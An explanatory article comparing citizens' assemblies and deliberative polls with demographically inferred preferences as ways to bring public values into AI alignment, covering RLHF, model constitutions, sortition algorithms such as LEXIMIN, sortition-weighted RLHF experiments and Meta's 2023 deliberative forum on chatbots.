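# Public input into AI alignment: citizen deliberation compared with values inferred from demographic data

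## How public values can enter an AI system

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as people intend. Public input into alignment means giving people outside the company that builds the system a say in which values it follows. The subject has grown with AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Each assistant is built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to write text in reply. Developers train the model further to favour some kinds of answer over others. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a few decision-makers typically make the consequential choices in this process.

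Proposals for bringing the wider public's values into AI systems take two broad approaches. One brings ordinary citizens together to learn about an issue, debate it and reach a judgement. The other estimates what the public values from demographic data (records of attributes such as age, education and religion) and earlier surveys, increasingly with the help of language models.

### A choice that developers cannot avoid

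Suppose a user asks an assistant whether euthanasia is wrong. The assistant could summarize the main arguments without taking a side, give a verdict, decline the topic, or ask whether the user is ill and suggest talking to a doctor. Each response rests on some view of what a good answer is. Someone who regards euthanasia as killing may find a neutral summary too permissive, while a dying patient who wants to know the law may find a refusal cruel. An assistant with no guidance on the question will still produce some answer, so leaving the matter open does not avoid the problem.

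Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that on political and social topics Claude should by default lean towards balanced information, try to represent several perspectives where moral consensus is lacking, and generally keep unsolicited political opinions to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do. This is a defensible default and also a value judgement, because somebody has to decide which questions lack a consensus and which perspectives to include. Anthropic adds that so many people send Claude similar messages that its responses are more like policies than individual choices, and recommends imagining 1,000 different users sending the same message. In the euthanasia case, these might include students, nurses, relatives of the dying and people in despair.

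A developer who could make a model follow any instruction perfectly would still have to choose the instruction. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), intelligence can often take the place of detailed rules in fields with objective measures of success, such as mathematics, but it does not by itself determine which trade-offs to make between values. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) makes the same distinction more formally, separating the technical problem of building constraints that work into a system from the normative problem of deciding what those constraints should be. Solving the normative problem means identifying the reasons that bear on a case, measuring their strength and combining them into a verdict. With euthanasia, the reasons might include the patient's autonomy, the risk of pressure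 on vulnerable people, the law where the user lives and ordinary tact. Reasonable people disagree about which of these count and how much.

### Preference data

Values can enter a model through its training examples or through a written text. The best-known method of the first kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people preferred. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it in three steps:

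1. Developers train a language model that can follow users' questions.
2. They collect preference data, which are records of which of several responses a person judged better, and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict such judgements.
3. They adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model.

Take the euthanasia question again. Reply A summarises the arguments on both sides, and reply B declares euthanasia wrong in all circumstances. A rater picks A. In the notation of Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, the resulting record has four parts: the prompt, the preferred response, the rejected response and the identity of the rater. The reward model gives each reply a score, r, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

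P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will choose A 50% of the time. If A scores one point higher, the prediction rises to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same recorded choices.

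A record of which reply a rater preferred doesn't include the reason. The rater may have valued neutrality, or may simply have liked the longer reply. So the values that reach the model depend heavily on who the raters are and what instructions they follow. For its early model InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers, and chose them partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers on a labelling task, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

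In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that RLHF implicitly assumes that each rater has a preference, that the comparison captures it, and that combining the answers recovers a true signal when raters disagree. These assumptions are reasonable when one reply is plainly better, but less so for judgements of harm or political neutrality. Even "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, in which case an apparent clash of values is partly a difference over what the question meant.

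RLHF is now one stage among several in what developers call post-training, and much of the direction comes from written documents.

### Constitutions and model specifications

A constitution, or model specification, is a written statement of how an AI model should behave, which developers use in training or evaluating it. OpenAI's version, the Model Spec, has a few hard rules that neither users nor the businesses building on the model can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. When it published the first version, OpenAI (2024) wrote that rules were unsuitable for many conflicts between objectives, and gave questions about controversial topics as an example. The model's answer to a question about euthanasia therefore depends mostly on defaults.

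The principles come with worked examples. In one, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply helps with the plan, while the disapproved reply begins by raising ethical questions for the user to consider. Many people would prefer the disapproved reply, which suggests that the choice of a single example can matter a lot.

The text has to reach the model somehow. Anthropic has Claude itself use the constitution to generate training material, including conversations to which it is relevant, responses that fit it and rankings of possible responses. A simplified version for the euthanasia case runs as follows:

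1. The drafters write a principle, for instance that on contested moral questions the assistant should present the best case for each main view.
2. A model reads the principle alongside replies A and B, and ranks A higher.
3. Developers use that ranking in training, much as they would use a human rater's choice.
4. They test the finished model against the text.

The ranking in step 2 looks like other preference data, but its source is a sentence that anyone can read and dispute, whereas nobody can read through a hundred thousand comparisons and summarize them. The drawback is that a model now interprets the sentence, and general words can be interpreted in many ways.

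Company staff still do most of the drafting. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final version. Public feedback has also led to many revisions. Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on its constitution. Both companies have also run exercises in which members of the public made the judgements.

Steingrüber and Baum argue that RLHF and constitutions solve only the technical problem and leave open whose values count. For example, philosophers could dictate what raters should prefer, and a cross-section of the public could write a constitution. Bachmann and colleagues list other places where the public might have a say, from the choice of training data back to whether anyone should build a system for a given use.

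### Two routes, and the forms between them

In the deliberative approach, organisers form a citizens' assembly, or mini-public, by choosing members by lottery (sortition), usually with quotas so that the assembly resembles the population. On euthanasia, members might hear from palliative-care doctors, disability campaigners, lawyers and clergy, discuss the matter in small groups, and then state their own judgement on that question by recommending how an assistant should respond.

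The inferential route relies on existing data, so nobody has to meet. An analyst takes a census table and past surveys on related subjects, then uses a statistical or language model to estimate how people in each demographic group would judge the assistant's reply. The analyst then averages the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the population. The results are called inferred preferences because they are values attributed to people without asking them the question at issue.

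A citizen assembly can draft principles for an AI system or rate pairs of replies. A model of public opinion can also supply ratings, and it can predict which principles would win support.

Several methods lie between these two, and it helps to order them by how much of the judgement people supply themselves.

| Form | What people do | What others supply |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Learn, discuss and judge the question | Evidence and facilitation |
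| Ordinary survey | Answer the question once, usually unprepared | Weights that correct the sample |
| Reweighted ratings | Compare particular AI responses | Weights, and the step from those responses to new ones |
| AI agent after an interview | Explain their views on the topic | The arguing, and answers to points that the interview missed |
| AI agent with a stored profile | Explain their views on other topics | An opinion on this topic, and the arguing |
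| Estimate from demographic data | Nothing on this question | The whole answer |

An ordinary survey asks people directly, but the people who respond rarely match the population. Researchers therefore give some respondents more weight so that the sample matches known population totals for characteristics such as age, education and region. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes this weighting as standard. Weighting removes the bias due to the sample's make-up if the totals are right and every group has enough respondents.

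The same correction works on the raters who supply preference data. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) weights each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the rater pool. Suppose people over 65 make up 20% of the population but 5% of the raters. Each older rater then has a weight of 4 and each younger rater about 0.84. If 70% of older raters and 40% of younger ones prefer reply B, weighting raises support for B from 41.5% to 46%.

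Sana and colleagues instead base the weights on sortition. They imagine a lottery that draws panels resembling the population from the existing pool of raters, and calculate each rater's chance of selection. Developers can draw one panel and train only on its members' choices, or keep everyone's choices and weight each rater by that chance. The two training objectives are the same on average over all the panels the lottery could draw. Using a single panel is closer to a real assembly but discards the other raters' choices. Both options borrow an assembly's method of selection, but the raters do not deliberate.

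Agent representatives are AI agents that interview a person, or receive a description of one, and then argue on that person's behalf in a discussion. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each agent interviews the person it represents, the agents exchange messages in rounds, and another agent redrafts the policy as they go. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such agents with pure simulations, in which the people simulated cannot see, approve or correct what a model produces in their name. The paper's own platform lets users edit or withdraw anything their agent has contributed. It also lets an agent join new discussions unprompted, using a stored record of what the user said before. An opinion produced this way is an inferred preference until the user checks it, so the same agent may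 present views the user has checked at one time and inferred views at another.

### Representativeness, legitimacy and feasibility

People often confuse three meanings of *representativeness*. A group is representative in its attributes if its mix of ages, sexes, regions and so on matches the population's. A set of answers is representative of opinions if it matches the answers the population would give today. It is representative of considered opinions if it matches what the population would think after hearing the relevant facts and arguments. Whole populations do not deliberate, so nobody can observe their considered opinions, and a sample of people who deliberate can at best provide an estimate.

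A long line of survey research supports the distinction between opinions and considered opinions. People often answer questions on which they have no settled view, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic example in which people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate. A developer could use a method that reproduces such answers perfectly and still learn little about what people value.

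All three meanings also depend on which population is meant. AI use rises with education and falls with age, so *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* weights its survey to match AI users rather than all adults. That may be right for questions about a product, but it is much less obviously right for questions about euthanasia, because an assistant's answers can affect patients and relatives who never use it.

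A decision has *legitimacy* when people have reason to accept it as rightfully made, even if they disagree with it. Steingrüber and Baum reason that if developers could prove one answer on euthanasia correct, the proof would justify building that answer into an AI system. Without such a proof, advocates of democratic methods hope to justify the choice politically, on the grounds that the people affected had a say. Defenders of rule by experts doubt that this is needed. Matching the public's views does not by itself provide a political justification. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that where preferences conflict, preserving the distribution of values is insufficient, and a fair procedure has to combine them. A feeling of fairness is not enough for legitimacy either, because participants can be satisfied with a process that had no influence on the outcome.

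*Feasibility* means that a developer can use the method at an acceptable cost, in time, within the law, and for as many questions as arise. Low and colleagues note that citizens' assemblies are slow and expensive to convene and reach only a small part of the population at once. Some choices need technical training, and Anthis and colleagues add that others depend on private information that companies and governments cannot readily share. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead, and a recommendation that takes a year may concern a model no longer in use.

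A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A panel can match the census on every listed attribute and still lean to one side on euthanasia if people with strong feelings about it were more likely to accept the invitation. A well-run assembly might produce considered opinions that opponents have reason to respect, but it would be impractical for settling ten thousand small questions of wording. A language model could answer all of them overnight, but even if it predicted the public's answers without error, citizens who objected to the result could still say that nobody had consulted them.

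## Choosing people who resemble the population

An assembly that advises on how an AI assistant should discuss euthanasia might have a hundred seats. Its claim to speak for millions of people depends heavily on who fills them. The simplest fair method would be to draw names from a list of all adults, with the same chance for everyone. Each group would then have, on average, its proper share of the seats. In practice most people decline. According to Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, only 2 to 5% of those contacted are typically willing to serve, and they differ from everyone else. Organisers of sortition therefore follow a longer procedure:

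1. They send invitations to thousands of people or households, which they choose at random.
2. Those who accept form a pool of volunteers and give details such as their age and education.
3. The organisers set quotas, which are a minimum and maximum number of seats for each group, close to its share of the population. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women.
4. A computer draws a panel at random from the pool, subject to all the quotas.

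Six committees of the House of Commons set up Climate Assembly UK to advise on reaching net zero emissions by 2050. The assembly sent 30,000 letters, 80% of them to random addresses across the country and 20% to random addresses in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. *The path to net zero*, the assembly's report, says that 1,748 people volunteered, or 5.8% of the number of letters. Anyone aged 16 or over in a household could reply, so the letters reached about 60,000 eligible people, of whom about 3% volunteered. A computer picked 110 volunteers, with no more than one from any household, and 108 of them came to the first weekend.

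The quotas covered six demographic attributes and how concerned people were about climate change, which the organisers compared with a national opinion poll. A selection of the results shows how close the match was.

| Group | UK population (%) | Assembly members (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 29.4 | 26.9 |
| Women | 51 | 50.9 |
| Ethnic minorities | 13 | 16.7 |
| No or lowest-level qualifications | 36.3 | 36.1 |
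| Rural residents | 18 | 20.4 |
| Very concerned about climate change | 52 | 49.1 |
| Not very concerned | 9 | 14.8 |
| Not at all concerned | 5 | 2.8 |

### Self-selection

Self-selection is the tendency of some kinds of people to volunteer more than others. Suppose half the population are graduates, and organisers invite 1,000 graduates and 1,000 non-graduates to volunteer for 10 seats. Eighty graduates and 20 non-graduates accept. A plain lottery among them would give graduates eight seats on average. With a quota of five seats for each group, a graduate who volunteers has a 6.25% chance of selection (5/80), and a non-graduate who volunteers has a 25% chance (5/20).

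Although graduates who volunteered had worse odds in the lottery, invited graduates and non-graduates had the same 0.5% chance of getting a seat, because the lottery offset the difference in how often they volunteered. An invited graduate had an 8% chance of volunteering and then a 6.25% chance of being selected. For a non-graduate, the figures were 2% and 25%.

Flanigan and colleagues turned this idea into a general rule in their 2020 paper. If person i would accept an invitation with probability q_i, and there are k seats, then that person's chance of moving from the pool to the panel should be

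π_i = k × (1/q_i) / (sum of 1/q_j over all volunteers j)

In the example, 1/q is 12.5 for a graduate and 50 for a non-graduate, and the sum over the pool is 2,000. The rule therefore gives the same 6.25% and 25%. Its advantage is that q can depend on many attributes at once.

Nobody observes q, because organisers know who volunteered but usually know nothing about the people who ignored the letter. The paper estimates it by comparing Climate Assembly UK's volunteers with respondents to the European Social Survey, a large survey of the general public. It estimates that people were more willing to take part if they were highly educated, older, urban, male or non-white, and that education had the strongest effect. The least willing type of person in the pool had an estimated 0.78% chance of accepting, compared with an average of 2.9%.

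These estimates rest on the strong assumption that willingness to volunteer depends only on the attributes in the data. If non-graduates who trust public institutions are much more likely to volunteer than those who don't, the five non-graduate seats will go mostly to the trusting ones, and correcting for education won't reveal the problem.

The organisers of Climate Assembly UK anticipated one version of this, so they set a quota on concern about climate change. Even so, Flanigan and colleagues found that only four volunteers were "not at all concerned", when a proportional panel would have needed six or seven. They argue that the organisers should have sent far more letters. The final assembly included three of these volunteers, but it had enough extra members who were "not very concerned" that the two groups together were slightly over-represented. However, people who are mildly doubtful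 about climate policy may not argue the way people who reject it would.

### How the lottery works

With seven overlapping quotas, a very large number of different panels may satisfy them all, so the organisers need a rule for how often to pick each. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes an older rule, which it calls LEGACY, that fills one seat at a time. At each step, LEGACY finds the group with the largest shortfall relative to the number of its members still available, and picks someone from that group at random. If it can no longer meet the quotas, it starts again.

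LEGACY usually finds a valid panel, but it can give volunteers very unequal chances of selection. In the paper's example, 200 seats are filled from a pool of 1,000 conservative men, 999 liberal women and one conservative woman, with quotas of at least 99 women, 99 men, 99 liberals and 99 conservatives. These quotas can be met while giving every volunteer a 10% chance. But LEGACY alternates between liberal women and conservative men for the first 198 seats, which leaves the conservative woman with a chance of about 0.2% at best.

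The paper's replacement, LEXIMIN, chooses among all lotteries over panels that meet the quotas. It first makes the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then raises the next-lowest as far as it can without reducing the first, and so on up the list.

A pool of five people shows how this works. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an older man and Ella is an older woman. The panel must have exactly two young people and one older person, including at least one man and one woman. Five panels meet these conditions. Only Bob and Ella can take the older person's seat, so their chances must add up to 100%, and the lower of the two is highest when each has 50%. LEXIMIN sets those chances first, then gives each of the three young people a two-thirds chance of getting one of the other two seats. LEGACY gives Ella one-third and Bob two-thirds, although the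 quotas don't require that gap.

Real pools have too many valid panels to list, but the fairest lottery can always be built from at most n + 1 of them, where n is the number of volunteers. The program starts with a few panels, works out the fairest lottery over those, and then searches for another panel that would improve it. It repeats this until no such panel exists, then draws the final panel at random from the lottery. On an ordinary laptop, this took between one second and 67 minutes for the ten real assemblies that the paper examined.

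LEXIMIN was much fairer than LEGACY. In nine of the ten assemblies, some volunteers had almost no chance of selection under LEGACY. The biggest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%. The lowest chance any volunteer had was at most 0.03% under LEGACY, compared with 2.6% under LEXIMIN. In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than anyone had under LEXIMIN. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits assemblies, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels.

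Many political theorists value equal chances of selection because they express the idea that each citizen has the same claim to a say. Equal chances also help prevent the same kinds of people from being excluded each time. The selection algorithm LEGACY was likely to exclude them repeatedly because the people it passed over tended to have several attributes that were common among volunteers.

LEXIMIN can also make the lottery easier to check. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped the organisers convert its output into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines then drew the three digits live. Volunteers could look up how many panels included them, so someone on 47 panels knew that their chance of being selected was 4.7%.

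A balanced panel can become unbalanced if members drop out before it meets. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, examined who dropped out of 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with the least education and people in less permanent housing dropped out at higher rates. Organisers often keep alternates on standby, but must choose them before knowing who will leave. The paper's method uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's risk of dropping out, simulates many possible sets of dropouts, and chooses the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real assemblies, it kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual rules of thumb and needed fewer alternates.

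### The limits of a small panel

Even if everyone accepted an invitation, a random panel would differ from the population by chance. Suppose a share p of the population holds some opinion. In a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a panel of 150 people and an evenly divided public, the margin of error is 8 percentage points. If exactly half of all adults thought an assistant should never give a verdict on euthanasia, then in about 19 of 20 such panels, between 42% and 58% of members would hold that view at the start. A starting split of 54 to 46 would therefore be weak evidence about which side had the majority among the public. Halving the margin would take 600 people, and an event of that size would have to be run very differently.

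Small minorities fare worse. A group that makes up 2% of the population can expect three seats out of 150, but about one random panel in 20 would have no members from it, and about one in five would have no more than one. A quota can guarantee the three seats, but not that three people will reflect the range of opinion within their group. If members discuss the issue at tables of eight, most tables will include none of them. Organisers sometimes respond by giving a small group extra seats. Climate Assembly UK did this for Northern Ireland, partly so that one member's illness would not leave it poorly represented, and Northern Ireland ended up with four members.

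The formula applies only loosely to a citizens' assembly, whose members are volunteers picked within quotas. Quotas remove chance variation in the attributes they cover and somewhat reduce it in opinions closely correlated with those attributes. But the formula also assumes that willingness to serve is unrelated to opinion. If it is related, a larger panel will only reproduce the volunteer pool's bias more precisely.

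### What quotas leave out

Quotas on single attributes don't control how those attributes combine. A panel of 100 could meet quotas of 50 women and 50 people under 45 yet consist entirely of younger women and older men. LEXIMIN would not normally produce a panel this skewed, but milder forms of the problem do occur. For one nationwide British panel, Flanigan and colleagues compared each two-attribute group's expected share of seats with its share of the population. Most were close, but a few differed by more than 15 percentage points under both LEGACY and LEXIMIN.

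They also found a pattern in the errors. A two-attribute group's share of the seats was close to the product of its two quotas, as if the attributes were unrelated. For example, if 30% of people are over 60 and 36% have few qualifications, multiplying gives 11% for older people with few qualifications. But if older people had less schooling than younger ones, that group's true share might be 16%, and the panel would tend to have too few of them and too many older people with degrees.

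Organisers cannot set a quota for every combination of attributes. The categories Climate Assembly UK used for its seven attributes allow 8,640 combinations, and it had 110 seats. Organisers can add quotas for a few combinations that matter particularly to the issue, or they can have the program penalise lotteries that depart from the true shares of such groups, which would make individuals' chances of selection somewhat less equal.

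The lottery partly makes up for the crudeness of the categories. A quota fixes how many seats a group gets, but chance decides which of its volunteers fill them, so nobody is picked for holding the group's typical views. Climate Assembly UK had no quota for occupation, yet its members included engineers, health workers, full-time carers and a man who had spent 22 years in the army. Two retired women from the same region, with the same schooling, could say quite different things about how a parent died or what they fear from doctors. An analyst who assigned both women their demographic group's average view would lose that difference. However, the lottery preserves only the variety among volunteers, which may differ from the variety among people who never reply to the invitation letters.

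### Sortition for AI raters

Sortition needs a pool of people with known attributes, and a few preference datasets provide one. For PRISM, a public dataset, raters talked with language models, scored several candidate replies at each turn and answered questions about themselves. The sortition-weighted version of RLHF, outlined in the previous section, applies LEXIMIN to these raters. Sana and colleagues started from 1,394 raters and set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members.

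The training objective builds on an error for each comparison, ℓ, which is large when the model favours the reply that the rater rejected. For rater i, who made N_i comparisons, the average error is

L_i = (1/N_i) × (sum of ℓ over that rater's comparisons)

Training on one panel of k members minimises the plain average of L_i over the panel. Training on everyone minimises

L = (1/k) × (sum of π_i L_i over all raters)

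where π_i is the rater's chance of selection in the lottery. Dividing by N_i means that someone who rated 80 pairs has no more influence than someone who rated 20. The factor π_i then gives more weight to people from groups that are scarce in the pool. In the earlier example, the 80 graduates would each have a weight of 6.25% and the 20 non-graduates 25%, so each group would supply half of the total.

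The experiment trained Llama models, Meta's freely available language models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. It compared the two sortition methods with training on all the PRISM data unweighted, training on a subset that PRISM marks as representative of the United States, and no further training. The standard for judging the models was a set of 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the five models' answers to each question from best to worst, five times. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter models. The average score runs from 0, for a model that always came last, to 4, for one that always came first.

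| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sortition panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| US-representative subset | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted by sortition | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| No further training | none | none | 1.49 |

The order was the same for the two smaller models. In head-to-head comparisons for the largest model, the panel's version beat the unweighted version 62% of the time and the US subset's version 58% of the time. The version that weighted all the raters beat the unweighted version only 52% of the time.

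The evidence that a representative panel makes a model follow the public's principles more closely may be weaker than it first appears. The two sortition objectives are the same on average, so if representativeness were the whole explanation, the two methods should have produced similar models. Instead, the gap between them was about six times the gap between weighted and unweighted training.

Something else must account for much of the panel's lead. One possibility is repetition. Every model had the same number of training steps, so training used each of the panel's comparisons about 20 times and each comparison in the full dataset only twice. Sana and colleagues partly checked this by retraining the panel and US-subset models for fewer steps, until they had changed about as much as the others. The ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but training still used each of the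 panel's comparisons about 12 times. The lead could also be due to luck, since the experiment used only one panel and a second draw might have done better or worse. None of the five conditions trained a model on 145 randomly chosen raters, which would have been the most direct way to separate the effect of the quotas from the effect of a small dataset.

A further doubt is that the quotas matched the US population, but the lottery drew on raters from every country in PRISM. Only 56 of the 145 panel members lived in the United States, while 27 lived in Britain and 62 elsewhere. A widowed British Catholic of 70 counted towards the same quotas as an American with the same attributes, though the two might disagree about guns, healthcare or free speech. Because the benchmark came from Americans, one would expect the panel to do worse than PRISM's US-representative subset, since 61% of its members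 lived abroad, but it did better. Perhaps people in many countries share most of the 75 principles. Another possible explanation is that the panel gave each rater equal influence however many comparisons they had made, whereas the study describes no such correction for the US subset. Either way, the result is poor evidence that matching a country's demographics captures what is distinctive about its values. A fairer test would draw sortition panels from American raters only and compare them with random groups of Americans of the same size. Sana and colleagues say that they used raters from all countries to make the pool large enough, and they leave single-country panels to future work.

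A revised version of the study for the machine learning conference ICML, now called *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds tests of other panel sizes and weightings and a second preference dataset. It concludes, more cautiously, that the value of sortition depends on the dataset. The single panel still came first on PRISM, but weighting all the raters was more competitive where selecting a panel meant discarding a lot of higher-quality data. Weights may therefore be the better choice for a developer with a large and carefully collected dataset, even though a panel looks more like a citizens' assembly.

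### How much the raters' background matters

This effort assumes that different groups of raters would produce noticeably different models. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender on five scales, including toxicity and emotional awareness. The replies came from a model with no safety filtering, so raters were likely to disagree about many of them.

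The groups judged the same material differently. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives gave ratings about 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants gave ratings 44% higher than White participants did.

The study then trained separate models on equal amounts of data from each group, using seven different base models, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. The differences carried over, but they were small:

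- Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings.
- Models trained on White participants' ratings scored about 5 points higher on the same measure than models trained on Black participants' ratings.
- Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than models trained on men's ratings.

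These figures show that the choice of raters affects the model, but not which group's model is better. The scores depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates toxicity and emotional awareness, and the groups disagree about what counts as either.

How developers handled disagreement among raters had a larger effect. In a separate test, training on every individual rating cut toxicity by 24 points compared with the untrained model. Using only the majority's view of each reply cut it by 16 points, and using only replies on which all raters agreed cut it by 4. The gap of about 8 points between keeping all ratings and taking a majority vote was more than twice the difference between men's and women's ratings. Averaging the ratings cut toxicity by 23 points, so the harm came from discarding minority answers rather than from combining opinions. A developer who recruited raters in exact proportion to the population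 could still lose much of the benefit by taking a majority vote.

Raters within each group also disagreed a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Men and women each scored 0.38, liberals 0.39, conservatives 0.33, White participants 0.35 and Black participants 0.44. A developer who knows that a rater is a conservative or a woman can therefore infer only a little about how that person will judge a particular reply. This is a reason to choose several different people from each group and to be wary of letting any one of them represent the others.

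Some researchers have responded by leaving demographic groups out of the training method. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a set of reward models instead of one. If 70% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, about 70% of the reward models should score A higher. The method requires neither demographic records nor a record of which rater made which choice, so it can preserve a disagreement between two people with the same demographics. But it can only preserve disagreements among the raters. If few older people or non-graduates rated replies, their objections will be missing from the data, and a developer would still need quotas or weights to correct this.

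## What deliberation changes in people's judgements

An assembly gives a carefully selected panel information, arguments and time to think, which an ordinary survey does not. To find out how these change people's judgements, researchers have to ask the same questions before and after. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll for this purpose. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), its goal is to reveal the considered opinions of a representative sample of the public. Participants answer the survey again after deliberating, but they don't have to agree on anything or write recommendations.

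### How a deliberative poll works

| Part | What it is for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| First survey | Records opinions before any briefing | Answering the questions may prompt people to think again |
| Balanced briefing | Gives everyone the same facts and the main arguments on each side | The writers may leave out an option or argue one side better |
| Moderated small groups | Let people hear reasons from others unlike themselves | A few members may do most of the talking |
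| Questions to experts | Fill gaps in the briefing | Organisers choose the experts, and there is time for only a few questions |
| Second survey | Measures each person's opinion again | People who dropped out don't answer it |
| Control group | Shows how far opinions would have moved anyway | Its members may differ from the people who stayed for the event |

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, now holds many of its polls online. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) helped build the lab's platform and describe it in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. More than 30,000 people had used it by the end of 2025. Groups of 8 to 15 people talk by video, and software moderates the discussion. Anyone who wants to speak joins a visible queue and gets up to 45 seconds per turn. The software privately prompts quiet members, sometimes suggesting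 an argument from the briefing that the group has neglected. Members vote on when to move to the next proposal, and at the end they draft and rank questions for a panel of experts.

The software follows the lab's rules for human moderators, who must not express opinions, push for consensus or correct false statements. The ban on corrections keeps the moderator neutral but makes the discussion somewhat less accurate. If someone in a discussion of euthanasia wrongly says that it is legal throughout Europe, only another member or an expert can correct them.

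Gelauff and colleagues also describe a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, on a video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. The platform's developers admit they have not found an online substitute for coffee breaks and shared meals, where participants often come to understand one another better.

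### Chatbots, 2023

In October 2023 Meta held a weekend forum with the Stanford lab on how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who deliberated separately in each country. They discussed 38 proposals on matters such as whether chatbots should seem human, use what they know about a user, say things some people find offensive, or take part in romantic relationships.

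A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys but received no briefing and joined no discussion. The effect of the forum on a proposal's average rating, from 0 for strong opposition to 10 for strong support, is then

effect = (participants' rating after − before) − (control group's rating after − before)

One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service, even without informing that person. American participants' average rating of it fell from 5.11 to 4.15. The control group's rating also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77, without any deliberation, so the forum accounts for about 0.6 of the 0.96-point drop.

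The table shows some of the largest changes.

| Proposal | Country | Before (%) | After (%) | Effect on rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user (opposed) | Brazil | 42.6 | 56.9 | −1.15 |
| The same (opposed) | United States | 35.7 | 51.8 | −0.60 |
| Use them if the user is informed and can view and delete them (in favour) | Spain | 74.6 | 87.8 | +0.99 |
| Seem as human as possible if the user is informed (in favour) | Spain | 45.9 | 61.5 | +0.70 |
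| Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations (in favour) | Germany | 42 | 51 | +1.01 |
| Keep a chatbot with an entertaining personality to that role (in favour) | United States | 42.7 | 58.3 | +0.28 |

The last row shows why the control group matters. It records a rise of almost 16 percentage points, but about half of the increase in the average rating also occurred among people who took no part in the discussions, and the rest was small enough to be due to chance. Across 36 proposals and four countries, 30 of the 144 effects were statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would usually produce. Chance alone would have produced about seven. So the forum changed some opinions, but had no detectable effect on most questions.

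Even the significant results may not be due entirely to deliberation. The researchers split interested people at random between the forum and the control group, which should have made the two groups alike. But only 39% of those invited to the forum completed it, compared with 74% of the control group, because a weekend of discussion is a much bigger commitment than a second questionnaire. The people who stayed may have been more curious about AI or more open to changing their minds. In Germany, participants and controls already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event, when chance would produce about two. The proposal on national organisations was one of the 13, and about half of the large effect measured for it came from a fall in the control group's rating.

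A result that recurs in several countries therefore deserves more weight than a single large effect. In three of the four countries, deliberation significantly changed participants' views on two proposals about using past conversations. Participants became more opposed to using these conversations without informing the user, and more favourable to using them if users knew and could view and delete them.

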